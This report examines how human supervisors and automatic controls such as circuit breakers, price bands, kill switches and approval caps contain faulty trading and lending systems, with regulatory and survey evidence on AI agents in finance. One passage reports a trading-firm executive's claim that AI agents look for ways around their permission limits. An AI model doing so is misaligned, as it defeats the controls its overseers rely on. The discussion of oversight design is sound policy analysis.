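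That afternoon, an asset manager sold 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect a $75 billion portfolio. The manager's algorithm was set to make up 9% of the market's trading volume, which CME Group describes as a way of adapting to the market. Such an algorithm sells more slowly when trading is quiet and faster when volume rises, even if volume is rising because traders are panicking. According to the futures trade group FIA, E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was ten times its average level, so a 9% target would require selling ten times as many contracts as usual. But CME Group estimates that the manager accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

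Many traders also had stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. CME's "stop logic" pauses trading if this chain reaction would push the price too far. It paused trading in the E-mini at 2:45:28 p.m., just as the price reached its low for the day. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute, according to IFM (2011), a financial-markets institute. Prices rose once trading resumed.

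CME Group says the pause gave traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The timing supports this, but CME Group was defending its own system, and nobody can observe what the price would have done without the pause. The recovery was incomplete. FIA reports that the gap between the best buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were available than before the crash.

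A five-second pause gives trading programs, and people already poised to buy, enough time to send new orders, but it is too short for anyone to find out why the market is falling. A regulatory advisory committee thought the pause had worked well that day but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

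The futures pause did not directly stop trading in individual stocks. According to the SEC bulletin *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks in June 2010 and approved the current system of price bands, called Limit Up-Limit Down, in May 2012.

Exchanges calculate the bands from a reference price. Say a share's lower band is $95. Nobody can trade it at $94, which blocks a brief, mistaken price. If sellers are offering it at $95 and buyers do not accept those offers within 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes. Trading can then resume at a lower price if the share really is worth less.

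The bands faced a severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds (ETFs) that hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

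Funds that halted often halted again. In the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017), 90 of 462 ETFs had at least one halt, 50 had more than four, and one had 11. (The cover memo gives 90 as the number with no halts, but the detailed counts show the opposite.) ETF professionals who answered a survey on the SEC's website thought the bands had prevented many clearly mistaken trades. They also thought the five-minute halts were too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds reopened and immediately halted again.

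Some of the trouble came from the partly manual process that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) uses to open trading on volatile days. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the official opening, the exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there. Without current prices for the rest, the programs that quote prices for ETFs had trouble valuing the funds.

The slow opening also affected the market-wide circuit breaker, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), as summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The official S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for companies that the NYSE had not yet opened. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2% at its lowest, so the circuit breaker, which triggers at 7%, worked as designed and did not halt trading. Shares in the largest S&P 500 fund, which reflected current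 prices, were down 8%.

A market-wide halt might not have helped, however. The largest fund had recovered past its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause that began at the low would have outlasted the worst of the fall. Single-stock halts interrupted some recoveries. Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump* that 60% of these halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

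The late opening cannot explain all the price swings, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, even though it holds no NYSE-listed shares and all its holdings opened on time. The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, argued that the halts had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening. ICI had an interest in defending its members' funds, but the repeated halts fit its view that restarting trading was harder than stopping it.

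### Whether halts calm trading

Price bands seem to reduce brief, extreme price moves. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang counted large price changes that quickly reversed. They found fewer under the bands than in the period before any single-stock halts, and some evidence that the bands worked better than the first version of those halts. Markets changed in other ways between those periods, so the bands may not be the only reason for the decrease.

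The evidence on market-wide halts is more favourable but less independent. The MWCB Working Group, an industry committee that reviewed the circuit breakers, concluded that the halts of March 2020 appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the 7%, 13% and 20% triggers. The halts applied to everyone at once, so the review had no comparison group.

A limit can also hasten the price move it is meant to contain, which researchers call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6.5%, trading halts at 7%, and a fund manager must raise cash before the close. She may sell immediately for fear that a halt will prevent her from selling later. If enough managers do the same, their sales trigger the halt.

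*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports mixed earlier evidence on daily price limits. Some researchers found that limits slowed the movement of prices to their proper level and pushed volatility into later trading. Others found that volatility did not spill over after shares hit their lower limit. In one study, institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors, so professional experience does not seem to prevent it.

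How well a halt works also depends on what caused the fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a simulated market in which some traders had stop-loss orders. A price limit and a circuit breaker prevented falls about equally well when they had the same price range and duration. But the simulated falls came from mistaken orders, and the paper warns against applying the result to other kinds of fall. A halt after a mistake gives buyers time to notice that prices are too low, while a halt after bad news may only postpone the sales.

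### What stopping costs

A firm that stops a program halfway through a trade can be left with an unhedged position, one whose risk it has not offset. Say a program buys $50 million of one bank's shares and is due to sell $50 million of a similar bank's. If a supervisor presses the kill switch between the two trades and bank shares then fall 1%, the firm loses $500,000, whereas it would have lost little if both trades had gone through.

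The firm can then sell the shares quickly, perhaps at a poor price, or wait and accept the risk. The financial adviser Theodore Feight had placed orders to sell his clients' funds if they fell 15%. InvestmentNews reports that on 24 August 2015 those orders sold at prices about 30% down, because this kind of stop-loss order determines when to sell but not at what price. Most prices had recovered by midday, but the automatic orders had already sold the clients' funds at a loss.

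Traders may not be able to hedge cheaply in other markets during a halt. In the SEC's analysis of that morning, the average gap between buying and selling prices for options on the largest S&P 500 fund widened from 33 cents to $4.22. On a standard contract covering 100 shares, a trader who bought and immediately sold would have lost about $422 instead of $33. Options on funds that had halted also went longer without firm quotes, even excluding the halts themselves. This doesn't prove that the halts drove traders away, since the funds in most trouble were also the most likely to halt.

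Badly set controls cause trading halts that protect nobody. If a share did not trade in the opening auction, the exchange originally set the day's first reference price for the price bands at the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers. For a thinly traded share that closed at $12, those offers might be $10 and $30, giving a reference price of $20, so a sensible trade at $12 would look like a 40% crash. In July 2016, exchanges started using the previous closing price instead. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses fell by more than 75%.

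A drop that large suggests that many of the earlier pauses were unnecessary, but trading in those shares did not necessarily become orderly. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that straddle states had replaced some of the pauses. In a straddle state, the best price on one side of the market lies outside the bands, so nobody can trade at it. For example, the lower band might be $95, the highest bid $94 and the lowest offer $97. An owner who wants to sell at $94 cannot, and the share can stay in this state all day unless the exchange pauses trading.

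### Who has authority to stop, and whether they use it

Exchanges could choose to pause trading in a share that was in a straddle state. According to the SEC's analysis, about 141 straddle states a day lasted at least five minutes from August 2014 to December 2016, but as of November 2016 no exchange had ever declared a pause because of one.

This is weaker evidence of timidity than it looks, because a pause might have achieved nothing. Most of these shares traded little, and in more than three-quarters of the long straddle states nobody traded at all. Still, the record shows that formal authority to stop trading can go unused for years. A firm that lists a kill switch among its safeguards should also be able to say when someone last used it and how long they waited before doing so.

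Staff have good reasons to hesitate before stopping a program. If a supervisor stops a sound one, her manager can see the lost business that afternoon, but nobody can see the loss she prevents by stopping a faulty one early, and the incident may look minor. She can expect criticism for a needless stop and little praise for a correct one. A firm could correct this by promising not to penalise stops that meet a written standard, such as stopping when the desk cannot explain a position within one minute.

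It could also make the first response milder. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent built on a language model, with limits that the agent cannot change. When its losses reach a set level, the software restricts what the agent can do instead of halting trading. A supervisor should find it easier to accept a temporary approval requirement than a complete shutdown. But a person then has to approve trades while the agent is doing badly, which brings back the problem of limited time.

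Giving people more control over an algorithm does not necessarily improve results. *Controllability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of a robo-advisor, a service that invests money by algorithm. Giving customers control over the investment process raised their attention by about 29% but reduced returns by 3.9 percentage points, because they adjusted their portfolios by hand too often. Although these customers were not trained supervisors and were not dealing with a malfunction, the result is a reason to let many people stop a program but only a few change its trades.

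*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society report on AI agents, recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. A firm can check some of this with a drill, by starting a harmless test program without warning and timing how long the desk takes to stop it. The firm learns whether the supervisor can find the control, whether it works on the first attempt, and whom the supervisor thinks they have to call. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the mistaken orders in 2022, a problem a drill might have exposed.

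A drill is less useful for testing whether staff hesitate, because stopping a test program loses no business and angers no client. A drill can also do damage, as Knight found when data from a weekend test remained in use on Monday. A firm therefore has to check the removal of the test as carefully as the staff's response.

### Where human error returns

Whoever sets a limit usually has more evidence about false stops than about disasters. Over a year, a trading desk may see a limit block 50 sound orders and no catastrophic ones. The desk knows that a higher limit would have saved time on those 50 orders, but it has no comparable record of the harmful orders it would have let through.

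The pressure to raise a limit grows in a volatile market, when the limit interrupts trading most often. Citigroup made the mistake of tripling its price limit in March 2020 and leaving it there for two years. If the higher limit had expired after a week unless a manager renewed it, the old limit would have returned even if everyone had forgotten about the change.

People can also switch controls off while working on something else. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes AI trading agents that were supposed to have automatic stop-losses on nearly every position. From 13 to 25 August, during a move to new infrastructure, a configuration setting, not a decision by the agents, disabled the software that carried out stop-losses and profit-taking. A supervisor who believed that each trade had a stop-loss might have checked the positions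 less often during those 12 days, when they needed more checking.

People can also restart a system too easily, as Goldman's employee did in 2013. Software could make the second restart harder than the first, for example by requiring the operator to give a cause and get a colleague's approval after two stops within ten minutes. If a sound program triggers a limit once in 100 days, two triggers in one morning are much more likely to come from a fault or an unusual market than from chance.

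### Equivalents in lending

A lender can use similar controls but must measure different things. An approval cap limits how much the software can lend in a day without a person's agreement. If a lender usually approves $2 million a day and sets the cap at $3 million, an error that adds a zero to every loan will reach the cap within a few hours. But a fault that raises the approval rate from 60% to 68% adds only about $270,000 a day, so it will not trigger the cap. The cap also doesn't help people whom the software wrongly declines.

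Monitoring the approval rate can catch both errors if there is an upper and a lower limit. For example, a lender that receives 1,000 applications a day and normally approves 60% might use software that switches to manual review if the daily rate goes above 65% or below 55%. Random variation alone would push the rate above 65% about once in four years. A fault that raised the true rate to 68% would have a 98% chance of triggering the switch on the first full day. A fault that raised it to 62% would have only a 2.5% chance each day, and would last about 40 days on average before triggering the switch.

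Real approval rates also vary for other reasons. An advertising campaign that attracts wealthier applicants could push the rate above 65% even if the system is working correctly. Checking the inputs can give a faster and clearer signal. If 20% of applicants normally have no recorded debts and a broken data feed raises this to 35%, the change will stand out on the first morning, after about 200 applications.

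Switching to manual review requires many more underwriters. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 1,000 applications a day takes about 42 full-time underwriters, but a lender that normally refers 100 a day needs only four or five. If that lender had to review all 1,000 manually, hundreds of applicants would be waiting after one day, and tired reviewers would have a reason to hurry.

A payout delay is a less disruptive first step. The software can keep making provisional decisions while the lender holds back the money and staff look for the fault by comparing a few dozen files with the original documents. The delay has to be longer than the time the monitor needs to detect the problem. A 24-hour hold works with a daily check but not with a weekly one, which would find the fault after most of the money had been paid out. The wait hurts borrowers who need emergency cash.

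### The case for machine-native safeguards

The 2025 workshop paper *Illusion of Control* considers people too slow to oversee high-frequency trading and argues for relying on automatic controls instead of moment-to-moment intervention. Regulators and firms assume that a human in the loop keeps complex systems accountable, which the paper argues can create false confidence. Its examples include Knight and the 2010 flash crash.

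The paper proposes three layers of protection. Firms would limit what a model can do before approving it for use, circuit breakers would adjust to market conditions while it trades, and AI agents would monitor the system and refer only ambiguous cases to people. On this view, safety should come from the design of the system rather than from a human supervisor added at the end.

The flash crash supports the argument for automatic limits fairly well, since a five-second automatic pause came at the market's turning point and no person could have diagnosed the problem in that time. Knight is a less clear example, because an automatic limit would have helped, but so would better information and clear instructions for the staff.

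Recent AI trading tools strengthen the argument. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) found that, of 26 systems that connect language models to options trading, 17 could trade without a mandatory human step on each order, and 13 could incur losses with no upper limit. This can happen when a system sells someone the right to buy a share at $100 without owning the share. If the price rises to $300, the system loses $200 a share, less the fee it received, and it loses more if the price keeps rising.

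Two of the brokers' products required customers to approve every order but could still expose them to unlimited losses, because approving a trade doesn't limit how much it can later lose. A rule that the system may sell a call option only if the account already holds the underlying shares would limit the loss even if the customer approved every order without reading it.

The main objection to automatic limits, that they catch only the failures their designers foresaw, is strongest against limits that look for a particular cause. A rule against repeated orders, for example, would miss a program that makes each order slightly different. Limits on consequences are harder to escape. Nobody at Knight predicted that an old function would start again on one server, but a limit on total purchases and sales would have stopped the router whatever the cause.

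Even these limits work only if the designers chose the right consequence to measure and the measurement is correct. Knight's positions would have looked small on a net basis, and the market-wide circuit breaker in 2015 relied on Friday's prices. If a self-adjusting circuit breaker permits larger price moves when the market is volatile, a faulty program can also loosen its own limit by making the market volatile. A fixed ceiling above the adjustable limit would contain this, but it would cause some unnecessary halts in a real crisis.

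The proposed AI monitors may also share the trading system's mistakes. If both use the same broken price feed, the monitor can rate a faulty trade as clearly safe, and no person reviews it. Referring only ambiguous cases to people therefore misses these errors. The firm would also need to have people check a random sample of the cases that the monitor rated safe.

People would also receive harder cases, and perhaps very few of them. The laboratory evidence suggests they would be slow to notice a rare referral, and in the car-loan experiment, human underwriters did worst on complex applications. An automatic stop before each referral would at least give them time to investigate. This matters more in trading than in lending, because a lender can often hold the payout.

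Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, share the paper's doubts about human review but draw a different conclusion. They have stressed responsibility for the whole process more than checks on individual outputs, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Under that approach, a named manager would answer for the choice of limits, any later changes to them, and the decision to restart.

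## What regulators require and what firms report

Trading rules rely mostly on software to stop bad orders, and make people responsible for setting up and monitoring that software and accountable for what it does. Lending rules rely more on people, who must be able to change an automated decision or hear the applicant's objection to it. None of the main rules in either area requires firms to measure how many errors their supervisors catch.

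### Trading rules

In the US, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let clients trade through them. Their controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule does not require a person to approve orders before they go out. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, and every year the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

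The certificate gives one named person a reason to make sure the controls work, but it can become a formality. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and found that the firm's 2012 certificate covered its processes for maintaining and testing controls, but not whether the controls complied.

The European Commission's technical rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require more human supervision while the market is open. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and someone from an independent risk team must monitor it in real time. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market.

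The five-second limit applies to detection, usually the fastest part of the response. In 2022, Citigroup's covering desk received its first alerts within six seconds but did not pass them on.

A single legal time limit for staff to stop a faulty program would be hard to choose, because such programs lose money at very different rates. A regulator could instead require each firm to calculate its own limit from how fast its programs can lose money, then show that its staff can meet it.

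RTS 6 also covers mistakes like the one made by the Goldman employee who lifted automatic blocks without asking the traders. A firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must check the order first, and a designated person must authorise it.

Firms must also test their systems every year, for example by running them at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. These tests cover the kill switch and the monitoring procedures, but the rules set no time limit for a supervisor to respond. The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms also covered controls and procedures, and it gives no figures for how often staff stopped a faulty program.

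### Lending rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. A lender can still automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if another law allows it. In the first two cases, the applicant can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

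The word "solely" leaves room for a lender to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just because someone at the bank signs the refusal.

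Outsiders cannot easily tell when a lender relies strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but a high agreement rate alone does not prove that staff follow the score without reviewing it.

An applicant also needs to understand a score before she can contest it. In 2025, the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula alone is not enough.

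The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act allows firms to automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The firm must tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks for it. A lender can therefore leave human review until after the decision, when it depends on the applicant asking for it.

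The EU's AI Act is more specific about what a supervisor needs. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, but does not class trading systems as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The lender must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

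A 2026 amendment delayed these duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Where should AI operate in your process?*, a guide to human oversight from the software vendor ipushpull, also gives the later date as the deadline for Article 14.

Awareness is probably a weak remedy. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, bankers knew how their system treated gender and nationality, and still chose no better with its advice. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects causes of automation bias in the setting where people use the system. A lender could, for example, train underwriters to recognise automation bias but give them 100 files an hour to review.

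The table compares the jobs that the rules give to people.

| Rule | What people must do | When | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Watch trade reports and certify the controls | After trades, and once a year | How fast staff must respond |
| RTS 6 | Monitor algorithms and act on alerts | While the firm is trading | The time allowed after an alert |
| GDPR Article 22 | Intervene and hear objections | Usually after the decision | How many mistakes reviewers must find |
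| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Take a meaningful part, or review on request | Before or after the decision | How to prove that involvement is meaningful |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | While the system is in use | How well people must do this |

### What firms report about their AI systems

The latest evidence on UK practice comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks with some independence. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these results:

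| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone in some cases but need human approval in others | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm could report more than one kind of agent. The last row represents about two firms, so it could have doubled if a few firms had answered differently. No more than 9% of firms expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

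JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater forbid their AI agents to decide on trades, according to Báo Mới's *AI trong ngành tài chính*, a Vietnamese news report on the survey. These bans do not cover the conventional algorithms that already choose the timing, price and size of most professional orders, so people still do not make most trading decisions. The bans may also be hard to enforce. Ron Minsky, who helps lead technology at the trading firm Jane Street, says agents look for ways around the limits on their permissions, which he describes as a serious security problem.

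The 2024 survey also produced a figure of 2%, but it counted AI uses, whereas the 2026 question about agents counted firms. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of AI uses in 2024 involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those could make a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses. If every firm had 50 AI uses and one of them was fully autonomous, the share would be 2% of uses but 100% of firms.

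In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. If "autonomy" includes acting within preset rules, the two surveys may disagree less than the figures of 93% and 2% suggest.

Human approval before launch was widespread among UK firms, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). DIGIT reports that about half of firms used ongoing monitoring and about half used periodic review, although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy. Approval before launch cannot reveal faults that develop later, such as a break in a credit model's data feed.

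Supervisors may also struggle to understand systems that their firm bought. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems developed in-house, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for the most important third-party systems. According to Báo Mới, controls were fewest in customer and market conduct, which includes treating customers fairly and preventing price manipulation.

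A wider survey suggests that some banks lack a way to switch a model off. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes research among 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. Of these, 42% reported having no defined kill switch for AI models that cross preset limits, and only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, a change in a model's data or performance over time. Yet 76% expected banks to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. The software companies SAS and Microsoft helped produce the research and benefit if banks think they need better controls.

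All these figures come from firms describing their own practices. Two firms could truthfully report in a survey that a person approves each decision, even if one firm's reviewer catches nine errors in ten and the other's catches none.

### Supervisors' doubts about the human in the loop

The Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. According to its summary, published in February 2026, the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Participants also found it increasingly impractical to check a model by tracing how it turns inputs into outputs. Several wanted firms to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI.

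The Bank of England and the FCA convene the AI Consortium, a group of experts from industry and academia. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that human oversight will come under strain as firms move AI agents from back-office work into markets. Agents may act too fast for staff to refer a problem to senior staff before using a kill switch. Some members also worried that shutting down one system could block payments across the financial system.

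Others asked whether AI agents add new risks to algorithmic trading. One reply was that agents can respond differently to the same input, while traditional programs are predictable. A supervisor's response that worked in a rehearsal may therefore not work the next time.

By June, one working group had proposed a four-step response in which a firm identifies the type of failure, looks for signals that reveal it, sets the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and applies controls it chose in advance. With such a plan, Knight's staff could have known how large an unexplained position had to be before they disconnected the router.

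The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that meeting also note that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical everywhere. Members suggested wargames, in which a firm simulates a crisis to see how its systems respond to unexpected data. The minutes record the opinions of individual members, not official policy, and contain no measurements of how supervisors perform.

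A 2026 global survey, quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, similarly concluded that traditional manual oversight is a poor fit for AI in finance because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament in April that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had therefore asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

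In May 2026, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets around the world, published a toolkit for supervising AI. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) lists governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping among the toolkit's subjects. The toolkit is not binding, as Regulation Tomorrow points out, but it includes sample questions regulators can ask firms.

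According to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, IOSCO expects regulators to determine which of four levels of human oversight a firm uses. The levels are human in the loop, human on the loop, "human in control" (a person makes every decision) and "human out of the loop" (the system acts independently).

The levels describe how human oversight is arranged but don't measure how well it works. Knight's senior staff were roughly "on the loop" in 2012, and an examiner could have recorded that without learning how long they would take to disconnect a faulty router.

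The FCA has since published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. The regulator wants oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems. The FCA proposed no new rules.

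### The case for a named person, and the case against

Making a named person answer for a system can be useful even if she is too slow to stop an error. She has a reason to check the system's limits before anything goes wrong, and people harmed by it know whom to hold responsible. The FCA wants senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. In October 2026, the FCA and three other UK regulators said that a personal AI agent's ability to act independently does not reduce a firm's responsibility for it.

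Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, compared AI agents with older forms of delegation in a speech that November. According to Legal 500, his view is that an agent, human or software, can have different aims from the person who delegates to it. Firms already manage this risk with employees through governance, transparency and accountability, and Hall did not call for new regulation.

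The case for holding a named person accountable is more convincing for lending, where someone can often still reverse a refusal later. Completed trades usually stand, so holding a trading manager accountable has to work mainly by making them prepare beforehand. A Citigroup manager who had to justify the price limit every quarter might have noticed that it had stayed at its pandemic level for two years.

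Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article on the "moral crumple zone" describes how a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that the operator had little power to prevent. At Citigroup, the team that normally watched the alerts had a vacancy, and making the employee who was covering responsible for every missed alert would not have filled it. A senior manager who controls staffing and limits is usually a better person to name as accountable.

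Ben Green, who helped write the principles for algorithmic advice described earlier, makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, he argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and bring in their own biases. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. Officials may approve a system they would otherwise reject because they believe a person will correct its mistakes, and its developers can blame that person when it fails.

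Green wrote about governments, but his criticism also applies fairly well to lending. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies can depend on whether a person took part in the decision, so lenders have a legal reason to involve one. The criticism applies less well to trading rules. Rule 15c3-5 requires software to reject oversized orders whether or not anyone is watching, so it does not depend on a vigilant supervisor.

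People can usefully supervise some kinds of automated lending, since their discretion improved results in the field studies when they knew things the model did not. But the rules don't require lenders to give reviewers such information. The AI Act requires competence, training and authority, and an underwriter could have all three but see only the data the model used, with a minute to read it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A firm can name a manager who is accountable for a credit model without claiming that she will catch its mistakes. Green's objection applies when the firm cites her appointment as evidence that customers are safe.

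### Requiring tests before relying on oversight

Green would require an organisation that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the system went into use. For a bank or broker, a financial regulator could review the plan.

Suppose such a rule required 95% confidence that a lender's reviewers catch at least 90% of planted faults. The reviewers would have to catch 29 in a row, because reviewers who catch exactly 90% would do that only about 5% of the time. A lender could hide 29 faulty files among real ones within a month, but a trading desk that held one surprise drill every quarter would need more than seven years to run 29.

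The regulator could accept a lower standard for trading, such as 14 successes in a row as evidence of an 80% success rate, or combine results from similar desks. It would also have to count correct responses that came too late as failures. If no desk could stop a simulated fault quickly enough, the firm would have to rely on an automatic limit, but it would learn this before a real fault caused a loss.

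A test before launch would not show that supervisors will keep catching faults, since their attention may fade once real faults prove rare. Firms might also train staff to recognise the faults planted in the test. Regular, varied tests would reduce both problems, but they would cost small lenders proportionately more. A regulator could start with the systems that can do the most harm.

Reports from live systems could supplement the tests. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. Counting failures and near misses would reveal more problems than public enforcement cases do, but would still leave out errors that nobody noticed.
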